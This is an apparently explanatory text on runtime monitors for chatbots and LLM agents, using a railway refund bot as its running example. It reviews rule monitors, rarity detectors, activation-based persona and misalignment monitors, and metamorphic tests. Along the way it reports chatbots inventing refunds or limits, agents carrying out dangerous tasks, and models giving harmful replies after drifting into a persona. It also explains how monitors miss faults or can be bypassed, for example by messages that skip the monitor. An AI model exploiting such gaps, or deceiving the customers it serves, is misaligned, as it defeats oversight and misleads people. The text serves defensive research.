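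The working system probably discards removal messages before it applies this rule, since Gatti and colleagues report no such trouble. "Add, remove, add" and "add, add" then leave the same record, although only the second should raise an alarm. According to *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a monitor can be exact only if any two conversations that look identical to it have the same correct answer, so no rule applied to this record could be exact. A fix would have to let removal messages through and lift the ban when one arrives. RML can express this. Another factory rule, about placing one object beside another, already accounts for removals, using eight types of event.

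The monitor in this example would apply its rule correctly and still raise a false alarm, because the rule itself is wrong. Barr and colleagues would call the rule incomplete because it rejects correct behaviour. A designer won't find this kind of mistake by testing rules only on faulty conversations. The tests also need correct conversations, including unusual ones in which a position is cleared and used again.

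Gatti and colleagues timed their monitor on a 12-message conversation with six additions and six removals, in which no object was added at a position that had been cleared. The test chatbot recognised three intents (add an object, add an object beside another, and remove an object) and five kinds of detail, such as the object and its position. The delay was about the same without a monitor, with a dummy monitor that always returned "true", and with the real one. On accuracy, the researchers write only that "the monitor always works as expected". They give no detection rate or count of false alarms.

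### Blocking before or reporting after

Ferrando, Gatti and Mascardi (2023) had already introduced the Rasa version of the framework, which can halt the bot only after a wrong action. The version for Google's Dialogflow can act earlier but took more work. A 190-line script rewrites the chatbot so that every message passes through a newly generated program. That program sends each event to the monitor before it shows an answer or performs an action, and replaces the action with an error message if the verdict is false.

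If the monitor blocks a claim before the refund bot files it, the customer sees an apology. If the monitor reports the claim afterwards, someone has to cancel it, and the customer may already have read "I have filed your claim." The railway can still use a late report to contact the customer and correct the rule or the flowchart before the next customer arrives.

### When the bot writes freely

The factory monitor receives events with fixed names, because the chatbot has a list of intents and actions. A generative refund bot may have no such list, and it can promise money by writing "You'll get it all back", "Consider it sorted" or "The payment should arrive by Friday". Before a rule can apply, a program, usually another learned model, has to recognise each of these as the event "promise".

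Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, built such a system and tried it on Singapore's railway regulations. One regulation forbids chewing gum on railway premises. An expert writes it as

InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

and adds a plain description of each term. A language model then reads a text and marks each statement as true, false or unknown. In one story, Alex chews gum on a crowded train, and the gum lands on a stranger's shirt. The model marks it as true that Alex and the stranger are on the railway and that Alex chewed gum, and as unknown whether the stranger did. Ordinary logic then finds that Alex broke the rule.

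The main test used 304 short stories, of which 280 contained a violation. A researcher spent three days writing rules for 31 of the 53 regulations. Thirteen language models judged the stories, first alone and then with RvLLM as an additional check.

| Model | Violations found alone | Violations found with RvLLM | Safe stories accepted alone | Safe stories accepted with RvLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
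| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 100% | 82.6% |

Across all 13 models, the share of violations found rose by 15.7 to 50.2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues counted a story as flagged if either the model or RvLLM flagged it, so neither this share nor the number of false alarms could fall. False alarms became more common for six of the models, which the researchers attribute mainly to mistakes in turning the stories into statements. There were only 24 safe stories, so Gemini's loss of 17.4 points amounts to about four stories.

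In this test, the same model judged the story and translated it for the rules. A model that misreads a sentence when judging the story may well misread it again when translating. Some models can't do the translation at all. In another test, the smallest Qwen model failed to produce a usable translation for any of the 100 questions about which of two numbers is larger.

### Checking actions instead of sentences

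A designer can avoid much of the translation by attaching rules to actions that already have names. A generative bot can describe a refund in many ways, but to file a claim it has to call a particular function of the claims system. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed a rule language for such cases. Each rule has a trigger (an event such as a planned action), a check (conditions on the situation) and an enforcement (what to do if the conditions hold). The enforcement can stop the program, ask a person, carry out a different action, or make the language model reconsider.

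One of their rules applies to a simulated household robot that a language model controls. The action "pour" triggers a check of whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet. If a user tells the robot to pour water on a laptop, the rule stops it before it pours. The robot may water a houseplant because houseplants are on the list. For the refund bot, the trigger would be "file a claim", the check would be "no lookup has found this ticket", and the enforcement would be "stop".

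Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of program.

| Program | Without rules | With handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Household robot, ten kinds of hazard | Carried out up to 78.57% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the hazard | Carried out none |
| Household robot, safe tasks | Completed 58.62% | Completed 54.26% |
| Program that writes and runs code | Planned to run code 422 times after risky instructions | Rules flagged 333 of the 422 |
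| Self-driving car, eight scenarios | Broke a traffic law or got stuck | Passed all eight |

The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test collections, so the perfect scores show that the rules can stop dangers the researchers had in mind, but are weak evidence that they can stop others. One rule can still cover many cases. The pouring rule alone stopped 96 of the robot's 250 dangerous tasks. The checks took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the robot's tasks took about 10 seconds and the coding tasks about 25.

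In the coding test, the researchers reviewed the 333 flagged programs and found 58 harmless. They claim that AgentSpec caught more than 90% of unsafe executions, but 333 out of 422 is about 79%. The higher figure fits if one leaves out two categories in which the program ran code that turned out not to contain the expected fault.

Writing rules takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write them. Its rules stopped 87.26% of the risky code and worked in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too narrow, such as one about deleting important system files that covered only the files in the examples given to o1. Others were too broad, such as one that banned the robot from pouring anything, even water for a houseplant.

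For o1's robot rules, the paper gives a precision (the share of alarms that were justified) of 95.56% and a recall (the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped) of 70.96%. But it also gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, so it isn't clear how many dangerous tasks got past the rules.

The results of AgentSpec and RvLLM don't show which is better, because AgentSpec received commands such as "pour", while RvLLM had to extract facts from stories. A railway with a generative bot has to check both commands and text. It can use the function's name to check every claim the bot files, but to check what the bot tells customers, it needs a way to translate the bot's replies into facts that rules can test.

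### Attempts and effects

A monitor that blocks actions also needs a policy for what happens after a block. Suppose the refund bot tries to promise a refund too early, and the monitor blocks the message. The bot then looks up the ticket, finds that the journey was eleven days ago and tries again. If the monitor recorded the first attempt as a promise, the conversation already has a bad prefix, and the verdict stays false permanently. A system that blocks the bot whenever the verdict is false would then block a correct offer.

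AgenticRV, the system Ferrando presents in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, separates attempts from effects. The blocked message was an attempt with no effect, since the customer never read it. AgenticRV can check each new attempt against the effects that have occurred, and keep the failed attempt in a separate record for later review. Clearing the monitor's memory after each blocked message would be worse, because it could erase facts the rule still depends on, such as a successful lookup.

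This distinction allows a simple proof that blocking works. It needs four conditions, which for the refund bot are:

- Every promise passes through the monitor before the customer can read it.
- The monitor deals with one promise at a time and has an up-to-date record of the earlier effects.
- It rejects every promise that would break the rule.
- If it rejects a promise or fails to answer, the software really does hold the message back.

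At the start of the conversation, the bot has promised nothing, so the rule holds. If the monitor blocks a promise, nothing changes, and if it releases one, the third condition guarantees that the rule still holds. The rule therefore holds after every step of the conversation.

The proof is short, but a real service may not meet its conditions. The first condition fails if the bot can also send emails that bypass the monitor. With a generative bot, the third depends on the translator. If the translator doesn't label "Consider it sorted" as a promise, the monitor will release the message. The fourth fails if the railway lets messages through whenever the monitor is too slow.

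### What several monitors missed

AgenticRV gives each monitor its own selection of events. This can keep private data away from monitors that don't need it, but a poor selection can make a rule useless or distort a deadline. For example, if a member of staff must join within three messages, and the software discards small talk before counting, a customer could wait through ten messages without an alarm.

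Ferrando tested the system on a simulated program that repairs computer faults and sends reports about them. A history monitor required recent approval and a recent backup before each repair, and rejected any report that other software had labelled secret. A report monitor read the text and destination of each report. The test had seven scripted sequences with 34 requests.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
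|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| History monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When each monitor ran alone, the history monitor missed a report sent to an unapproved address because it didn't receive addresses. It also missed a secret report with the wrong label. The report monitor missed two repairs, one without approval and one with approval that was too old. Each monitor worked correctly on the information it had.

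A second experiment resembles a conversation about two refund tickets. The program was allowed to report a fault only if someone had given approval for that fault. With the full record, the monitors stopped all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the information about which fault each event belonged to, a report about one fault got through with approval for another. When the history monitor received the reports but not the approvals, it blocked both safe reports.

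These small tests show that a correct rule can miss a fault or raise a false alarm if it doesn't receive the right events. The tests had known answers, and scripts rather than a language model chose the actions. Ferrando also ran four examples with a small Llama model, once each, and all went as planned. None of these results show how often a live chatbot would attempt something unsafe, or how often a monitor would catch it.

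### Two rules for the refund bot

The railway could give its generative bot these two rules:

1. The bot must not promise a refund for a ticket until a lookup has found that ticket and a journey in the last 30 days.
2. Whenever the bot states a time limit for claims, the limit must be 30 days.

Rule 1 depends on the history of the conversation, so the monitor keeps a list of the tickets the bot has looked up and found valid. Rule 2 needs only the current message. Both apply to the two conversations below, which begin the same way.

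| Step | Good conversation | Bad conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer gives ticket number RX4821 | The same |
| 2 | The lookup finds a journey eleven days ago | The same |
| 3 | "Your ticket for York qualifies for a refund." | The same |
| 4 | The customer asks about a second ticket, RX5560 | The same |
| 5 | The lookup finds a journey 50 days ago | "That one qualifies too." |
| 6 | "This ticket is too old. You can claim within 30 days of travel." | "You can claim within 90 days." |

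After step 2, the list of valid tickets contains RX4821, so the promise in step 3 obeys rule 1. In the good conversation, the lookup in step 5 adds nothing to the list because the second journey is too old. The bot then refuses the refund and states the right limit. Neither rule triggers an alarm, but both verdicts stay inconclusive to the end because the bot could still break either rule in its next message.

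In the bad conversation, the bot promises a refund for RX5560 in step 5 while the list contains only RX4821, which breaks rule 1. The three-row machine from earlier would have accepted this promise, because it recorded only that the bot had found some ticket. Step 6 breaks rule 2, because 90 isn't 30. If the monitor checks messages before the customer reads them, it can block both messages.

Neither rule contains a correct reply for step 5. The bot could have obeyed both rules by looking up the ticket first, asking the customer to wait or passing her to a member of staff.

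The result still depends on the translator correctly linking "that one" to RX5560. If it links the phrase to RX4821 instead, the event becomes a second promise about a valid ticket, and rule 1 accepts it. The railway could reduce this risk by requiring the bot to name the ticket in every promise.

### Faults that no rule mentions

Suppose the bot finds a valid ticket that cost £40 and writes, "Your ticket qualifies for a refund of £400." The message passes rule 1 because the bot has found the ticket, and rule 2 because the message doesn't mention a time limit. The railway can add a rule about amounts, but only if someone thinks of this fault or a customer reports it. The same is true if the bot advises a customer to throw away her ticket before the railway has paid her, or gives her another passenger's address.

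A third test of RvLLM shows how many faults a short list of rules can miss. Zhang and colleagues gave 12 language models 40 inequalities from school mathematics exams and wrote three rules, each about a common mistake, such as factorising an expression wrongly. The models gave 144 wrong answers, 61 of which contained a mistake that the rules covered. RvLLM caught 45 of the 61 with DeepSeek-V3 as the translator, but only 23 with a smaller Qwen model. Even a perfect translator would have missed the other 83 wrong answers, because none of the three rules applied to them.

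## Can a monitor recognise a faulty reply because it is unusual?

Neither of the refund bot's two rules covers a promise of £400 for a £40 ticket. But if the bot has never offered anyone ten times the price of a ticket, a monitor could flag the message for that reason alone. The railway would train the monitor on past conversations and set it to flag replies that are rare enough, without needing a rule about amounts.

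A common measure of rarity is surprisal, in bits:

surprisal = −log₂ P(reply | situation).

A reply that occurs half the time has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Suppose the railway has 10,000 past cases in which the lookup didn't find the ticket. The bot offered a member of staff in 6,000 of them, so that reply has a surprisal of 0.7 bits. It promised a refund in only 2, which gives 12.3 bits. An alarm set at 10 bits would flag any reply that occurred in fewer than about one case in a thousand.

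A reply that never occurred would have infinite surprisal. Developers avoid this by giving unseen events a small probability, for example by adding 1 to every count. With eleven possible actions (the ten approved replies and the ticket lookup), an action that never followed a failed lookup then gets a probability of 1/10,011, which is a surprisal of 13.3 bits.

Whether a monitor recognises a faulty reply as unusual depends on how its designer describes the situation. Refund promises are rare only after a failed lookup, so a monitor that ignores the lookup would not flag them as unusual. If the description is too detailed, almost every situation is new and there are no repeated cases to count. Counting whole sentences has the same problem, because a generative bot seldom repeats one. The monitor therefore needs to count some feature of the bot's behaviour that does repeat.

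### The order of the bot's actions

One such feature is the sequence of actions. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a monitor for programs that a language model controls. The monitor uses only the log of calls to outside tools, which shows the input and output of each call and the order of the calls. A company can record these calls at the gateway they pass through, without access to the model's instructions or reasoning. The refund bot's tools are the ticket database and the claims system.

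Suppose that in 10,000 past cases where a customer gave a ticket number, the bot's next call was a lookup 9,990 times and a claim 5 times. A claim straight after a ticket number then scores 11.0 bits, so the monitor would flag a skipped lookup even if nobody had written a rule requiring the lookup.

Some methods search for loops or other odd patterns in the sequence of a conversation. A monitor that looks only at this overall shape could easily miss an omitted step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the shape, since everything that remains looks like ordinary text and tool use. The paper's detector instead compares each step with a reference built from successful runs.

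The BETOLD dataset of 13,524 telephone service calls gives some idea of how well the sequence of turns can show that a call failed. To protect privacy, it records only the intents and details in each turn, not the sentences. A call counts as a failure if the caller hung up late in the conversation or was transferred to a person, and about a third of the calls failed. In *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025) gave the sequences to language models and asked which calls had failed.

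GPT-4o did best, with 77.7% correct after seeing four examples. But a program that always answered "no failure" would be right about 67% of the time. If a third of the test calls failed too, the published scores imply that GPT-4o found about 57% of the failures and that about 30% of its alarms were false. The models also had access to the whole call, and they used their general training instead of counting rare sequences. The test therefore shows how much information the order of events contains, not how well a rarity monitor would work.

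### The probability of the wording

A language model gives every token a probability, so a monitor can calculate surprisal for the wording itself if the bot's supplier provides those probabilities. If the supplier doesn't, the railway can run another language model over the finished reply, although that model may give high surprisal to different words.

In the earlier example of "You can claim within", the token "30" (probability 0.95) has a surprisal of 0.07 bits and "90" (0.01) has 6.6 bits. The usual measure for a whole text is perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token. Averaging hides the error, because the wrong number raises the average of a 30-token reply by only about 0.2 bits. The error also becomes less surprising as the bot becomes more likely to make it. If an old leaflet in the instructions raises the probability of "90" to 0.6, its surprisal falls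 to 0.7 bits.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether perplexity can detect material unlike a model's training examples (out-of-distribution data). They trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and then gave it texts from other sources. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

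Perplexity scored 0.424 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which is worse than guessing. The model's summaries of these articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles, even though some were useless. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". Perplexity did better on material less like news, scoring 0.909 on stories from Reddit and 0.800 and 0.851 on two sets of chat conversations.

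### Distance from past replies

Ren and colleagues got better results from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content usually get similar numbers. A monitor can store the embeddings of past replies and measure how far a new reply's embedding is from them.

Plain distance ignores how much past replies vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

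MD(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the new embedding, μ is the average of the past ones, and Σ describes how they vary. Take embeddings of two unrelated numbers, with an average of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The replies (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average on a ruler. But the first has a Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1 and the second one of 2²/0.25 = 16, because past replies hardly vary in the second direction.

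The researchers also subtracted each text's distance from a broad collection of web text, so a high score meant that the text was closer to general web text than to the examples. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, using this relative distance raised AUROC from 0.424 to 0.958. The researchers took the embeddings from inside the summarising model, but a company can also calculate embeddings with a separate program that needs only the text.

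The figure of 0.958 measures how well the method recognised articles from other publishers, not how many summaries were wrong. The method also failed on some unfamiliar texts. In a similar test with a translation model, no method scored above 0.511 on legal texts, which shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did. Likewise, a customer asking the refund bot about a bus ticket would use almost the same words as one asking about a train ticket, and the bot might apply the railway's rules to the bus ticket.

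Another weakness of the Mahalanobis distance is that it measures from a single average, which assumes that the texts form one cluster. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that texts from a generating model can form several. If the refund bot's offers lie around (−3, 0) and its refusals around (3, 0), the average is (0, 0). A reply that half offers and half refuses a refund could land there and get the lowest possible score, although no past reply resembled it.

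### Signals inside the model

While a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a character trait. They record the average activations when instructions tell the model to show the trait (h⁺) and when instructions tell it to do the opposite (h⁻). The direction is

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖,

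where the division makes its length 1. Multiplying new activations by d, position by position, and adding the products shows how far they point towards the trait.

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are directions of this kind. Wang's *Nautilus Compass* (2026) reports that they cover traits such as flattery, harmful intent and a tendency to invent facts, and that researchers have used them to track and change a model's character. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that all such methods need access to the model's internals. A railway that runs an open model on its own computers has this access, but one that rents a closed model usually doesn't.

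In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general direction by having three open models play up to 275 characters and subtracting the average activations for those characters from the activations for the model's normal, helpful character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to their normal character while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI.

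To test whether this movement predicts harm, the researchers asked a model to play a character and then sent it a harmful request. The further its first reply was from the normal character, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these correlations shows that distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The characters "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from normal, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Likewise, a railway chatbot's activations might shift when a customer says she missed her train because of a funeral, even if its answer is correct.

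In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used activations to check new versions of a model instead of single replies. Further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects. The researchers measured seven traits, including honesty and flattery, at regular points during such training. They called a version dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its scored answers harmful.

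| Monitor | Dangerous versions missed (of 217) | Safe versions flagged (of 251) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 4 | 5 |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 8 | 64 |
| Total movement of the activations | 52 | 5 |

The last row comes closest to measuring rarity alone, since it measures only how far a version has moved from the original. The seven-trait monitor also learned from labelled examples of dangerous versions. In a further test, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or harmless advice about extreme sports. For one model, Llama, training on the harmless advice moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous advice did, but the resulting model gave almost no harmful answers.

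A supplier could use such a monitor to decide which versions need a full test before release. It is much less suited to catching the refund bot's mistake about 90 days, because a bot can give a wrong time limit while being as polite and helpful as usual.

### When the customer does something unexpected

A customer's message can also be unusual. The Rasa toolkit has an experimental component, UnexpecTEDIntentPolicy, with the same architecture as TED. TED predicts the best next action, while this component estimates whether the customer's latest intent was likely at that point, given the example conversations in the training data. Several intents can be likely at once. If the actual intent scores below a threshold, the component triggers an action called action_unlikely_intent. Otherwise, the other policies determine the next action.

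Rasa sets a separate threshold for each intent using deliberately wrong examples. It takes part of a training conversation, adds an intent that never occurs there, and records the score. Suppose ten wrong examples for "confirm" score between 0.05 and 0.40. If the tolerance setting is 0, the threshold is high enough to flag all ten. At 0.1, the threshold drops so that the highest-scoring example passes. Raising the tolerance reduces false warnings, but it also lets more truly unexpected messages through.

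In Rasa's example, a restaurant bot asks which cuisine the customer wants, and she answers, "Does it matter? I want to be quick." The classifier labels this as a refusal. No training conversation contains a refusal at that point, so the bot asks about cuisine again. Flagging the conversation shows the designer that a training example is missing. Rasa presents this as the component's main use, since developers can't read every conversation and need to know which ones to read first.

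The refund bot could use the flag during a conversation. The customer typed "OK" after the bot had accepted her first ticket and refused her second. If nobody in the training conversations confirmed anything after a refusal, UnexpecTEDIntentPolicy could flag the "OK", even when TED's confidence is high enough to avoid the fallback. The flag has a confidence of 1, so it overrides TED's choice, and the bot could ask the customer what she means. A handwritten rule that also has a confidence of 1 would still take precedence, because it may cover a situation that the examples don't.

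An unlikely intent shows that TED is working without similar examples, but its reply may still be right. TED's reply to a likely intent can also be wrong. If a customer gives her ticket number when asked and the bot skips the lookup, the component doesn't flag the mistake because she has done nothing unusual.

Wang's Nautilus Compass also scores the user's message, but it doesn't need a list of intents. The tool, built for programming assistants, compares the embedding of each message with example sentences about good and bad practice. The score is the average similarity to the three closest good examples minus the average similarity to the three closest bad ones. The tool reached an AUROC of 0.83 on messages from real sessions, labelled by a language model.

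When its examples were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", the tool scored 0.51 on 100 artificial messages, about the same as guessing. Rewriting the maxims as concrete sentences raised the score to 0.79, and later changes raised it to 0.92. Wang, whose company develops the tool, also used those 100 messages to set its thresholds, so the 0.83 from real sessions is probably a better guide to its performance.

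### Replies that stop a conversation

Dialogue breakdown detection is based on people's judgements instead of frequencies. In the fifth Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, in 2020, researchers used conversations in which 15 to 30 people had labelled each of the chatbot's replies. "Not a breakdown" meant that the conversation was easy to continue, "possible breakdown" that it was difficult to continue smoothly, and "breakdown" that it was difficult to continue at all. A classifier learned to predict these labels from the text. In one example, a chatbot says that it's nice to go shopping alone and, two replies later, that it's fun to go with somebody.

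The best specialised classifier reached 77.9% on the English conversations, with both kinds of breakdown counted as one. In 2025, Ghassel and colleagues reported 84.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only four labelled examples in its prompt. Their headline figure of 85.5% comes from a random tenth of the test set. A much smaller model they trained for the task reached 81.5%, so a company could check every reply with a small, cheap model and send only the suspicious ones to a larger model.

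In *ChatChecker*, Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) gave GPT-4o a list of error types to look for, and it classified 66.9% of the English replies correctly, well below the 81% to 84% that Ghassel's group reported for GPT-4o on the full English test set. It is unclear why the results differ. The detailed scores in *ChatChecker* imply that people had labelled about 65% of the English replies as breakdowns, so a program that flagged every reply would have done almost as well as GPT-4o. On Japanese conversations, GPT-4o got 84.2%.

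Their monitor was less reliable at identifying what had gone wrong. On another set of Japanese breakdowns, its error types matched the human labellers' exactly 18.8% of the time, and at least one type matched 53.4% of the time. A designer would still have to read the flagged conversations to find the cause.

A breakdown is also different from a fault. A faulty reply such as "You can claim within 90 days" is easy to respond to, perhaps with "Great, thanks", while a correct refusal may annoy the customer so much that she leaves. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a paper on detecting failures before a conversation ends, defines failure for its customer-support monitor as a conversation that leaves the customer's problem unsolved or the customer dissatisfied. This definition has the same difficulty, because a refund bot that correctly turns down an old ticket may count as failing. If the bot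 falsely promised the refund instead, the conversation would count as a success until the customer tried to collect the money.

*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) finds a similar gap in emotional support conversations, where a failure often means that the user no longer feels understood. The faulty replies typically contain none of the surface errors that breakdown detectors check for.

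Language models also have trouble recognising customer service failures that look like successes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites a 2026 study in which Advani tested five models as judges of such runs on τ²-bench, using five kinds of instructions. No combination of model and instructions got an AUROC above 0.65.

### Rare but right, common but wrong

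All these methods except breakdown detection treat unusual behaviour as a sign of trouble. The table applies a 10-bit alarm threshold to four replies from different versions of the refund bot, using invented frequencies.

| Reply | Frequency in similar cases | Surprisal | Flagged | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a refund after a failed lookup | 2 in 10,000 | 12.3 bits | Yes | Yes |
| Tells a customer with a washed ticket to find the number in her confirmation email, which the railway did send | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | Yes | No |
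| Offers a member of staff after a failed lookup | 6,000 in 10,000 | 0.7 bits | No | No |
| Says that a ticket qualifies, because a faulty flowchart always skips the lookup | 9,000 in 10,000 | 0.2 bits | No | Yes |

The good advice about the email gets the highest score, and the fault that affects the most customers gets the lowest. If the alarm level were raised to 13 bits, the monitor would miss the false promise but still flag the good advice.

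Fluent false statements are especially hard to detect this way. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested embedding methods on answers that language models had based on retrieved documents, with the methods set to catch a fixed share of the false answers. They flagged no good answers when the errors were artificially created, but with real errors they flagged 50% of the good answers in a collection from GPT-3, 88% in one from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and 100% in one from ChatGPT. The paper suggests that GPT-3's false answers were easier to tell from good ones because its mistakes were cruder.

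These methods tested for a mismatch in meaning, which is small when a false answer is plausible. "You can claim within 30 days" and "You can claim within 90 days" differ by one number and would have similar embeddings. Cursor's invented device limit would not have looked unusual in wording or subject either.

Rarity is more useful for detecting replies that are completely out of place. Calls in which Woolworths' Olive talked about its mother would probably have stood out from other supermarket calls. If a monitor had sent the strangest calls to an employee, Woolworths might have found the old script behind those remarks before customers complained.

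### When past conversations are a poor guide

If the railway trains its monitor on conversations that already contain a fault, the fault will count as normal. Suppose the bot had promised refunds after 2,000 of the 10,000 failed lookups instead of 2. Such a promise would have a surprisal of 2.3 bits, and no sensible alarm would catch it. Nghiem and colleagues found the same problem with a monitor that used activations. When a model was already giving harmful answers before the extra training began, the monitor failed to detect it, and recalibration didn't make the monitor comparably reliable.

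Using only successful conversations as the reference helps if they followed the rules as well as reaching the right result. In the customer-service test by Yu and colleagues, about 80% of the conversations that reached the right result still broke a rule. A monitor trained on all the conversations with the right result would learn to treat rule violations as normal, so someone has to check the steps as well as the results.

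Customers' questions can also change while the bot stays the same. Before a rail strike, perhaps one customer in 10,000 asks about compensation for cancelled trains. On the day of the strike, 3,000 in 10,000 might ask. If the monitor still uses the old frequencies, it gives each correct reply about the strike a score of 13.3 bits, and staff get thousands of false alarms. With frequencies from the day itself, the score would be 1.7 bits.

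A change of model can also have the opposite effect and stop the monitor from raising alarms. When Nghiem and colleagues moved their monitor from smaller models to a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous version. After they recalibrated it with examples from the new model, it missed 16.4% of them. A railway whose supplier replaces the model should therefore test its monitor again, even if the number of alarms has fallen.

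Updating the reference frequently solves the problem of the strike but can hide slow changes. ChatGPT's goblins became more common over several months. If a word becomes 20% more frequent each month, and the monitor compares each month with the one before, the change is never more than about 0.3 bits. The word would be almost nine times as frequent as in a fixed set of conversations from a year earlier. The railway could use recent conversations to recognise new questions and an older set, checked by its staff, to detect gradual changes in the bot.

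## What do repeated questions and second models reveal?

A monitor doesn't need past conversations if it can question the bot again. Suppose a passenger named Anna asks a refund bot how long she has to claim, and it answers "30 days". The monitor then sends the bot the same conversation with only the name changed, from Anna to Tom, and the bot answers "90 days". The deadline doesn't depend on the passenger's name, so at least one answer must be wrong, and the monitor can raise an alarm without knowing which.

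Testers call this metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents it as a way to ease the oracle problem, because the tester checks how several outputs relate to each other instead of checking each one against a correct answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) writes the test as

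Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ,

where Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs and Rₒ is a relation between the outputs. The test reports a fault if the inputs satisfy Rᵢ but the outputs don't satisfy Rₒ. For Anna and Tom, Rᵢ is "the conversations differ only in the customer's name" and Rₒ is "the deadlines are the same".

Rₒ doesn't have to be an equality. If the bot accepts a ticket for a journey 20 days ago, it should also accept the same kind of ticket for a journey 10 days ago. That holds for any time limit, so the railway could keep using the test after changing its limit from 30 days to 60.

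A bot that tells every customer "90 days" passes both tests. When a generative bot fails the name test, the name may not be the cause. If the bot gives the wrong limit to one customer in a hundred, regardless of name, two answers will differ about 2% of the time. To find out whether the name matters, a tester must repeat both versions many times and compare how often each gets the wrong answer.

### A hotel room in "nowhere"

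In 2019, researchers tried metamorphic testing on a hotel-booking chatbot built with Google's Dialogflow toolkit. They used five relations to generate 104 test conversations from an eight-message conversation that led to a valid reservation.

| Change to the customer's messages | Expected reservation or replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a keyword with a synonym | Same | The bot didn't recognise some synonyms, such as "kids" for "children" |
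| Change a number | Same, apart from the number | No faults |
| Leave out a keyword | Different | The bot accepted bare numbers without "adults", "children" or "nights" |
| Replace a keyword with an unrelated word | Different | The bot accepted "nowhere" as a city and "kobolds" as children |
| Change the order of the messages | Different | Different, as expected |

In a later version of the experiment, which took its vocabulary from a formal model of hotel terms, the bot confirmed a reservation with the check-in date "thousand".

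The tests found real faults without anyone having to write out the correct reservation for each conversation. But some of the relations are doubtful. A good bot should be able to book "in Madrid" without the word "room", and it should make the same reservation whether the customer gives the date or the number of nights first. The relation about message order would count that identical reservation as a fault. The researchers expected different results because a tester doesn't know how the bot works inside, but they acknowledged that a reordered conversation might still produce a valid booking. A mistaken relation produces false alarms, as did the factory rule that banned a position even after someone had cleared it.

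### Shuffled answers

Similar relations work for language models. In an example from the 2026 survey, a model that classifies the feeling expressed in a text should give the same classification when a synonym replaces one of the words.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) applied a relation of this kind to 16 language models. They shuffled the options in a set of multiple-choice medical questions, which doesn't change the right answer. One Llama 2 model had an accuracy of about 35% in every order, yet it changed its answer to about 60% of the questions. A Llama 3 model with almost the same accuracy changed its answer to only 31%.

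One question described a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease. The base version of a Llama 3 model chose different drugs when the order of the answer options changed. The version trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline every time, despite its known risks in pregnancy. Shuffling the options therefore exposes the first model's error but not the second's.

The models in this experiment are several years old, and they picked from fixed options instead of writing replies, so the percentages don't apply to current chatbots. But they show how a developer who measures only average accuracy could miss answers that depend on an irrelevant detail.

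### Asking the same question ten times

A monitor can also repeat a question unchanged and check whether the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT (2023), an early method of this kind, samples several outputs and looks for sentences on which they disagree, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). It is based on the idea that a model gives more consistent answers about facts it has learned.

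Comparing the exact words would produce constant false alarms, since a generative bot can word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "You have 30 days" and "Claims close 30 days after travel" do, and a language model can check this in both directions. The monitor then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

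semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over all groups c.

In the original method, p(c) comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a simpler version in which p(c) is the share of answers that fall in group c. This version performed about as well, and it works with models accessed through an API that returns only text.

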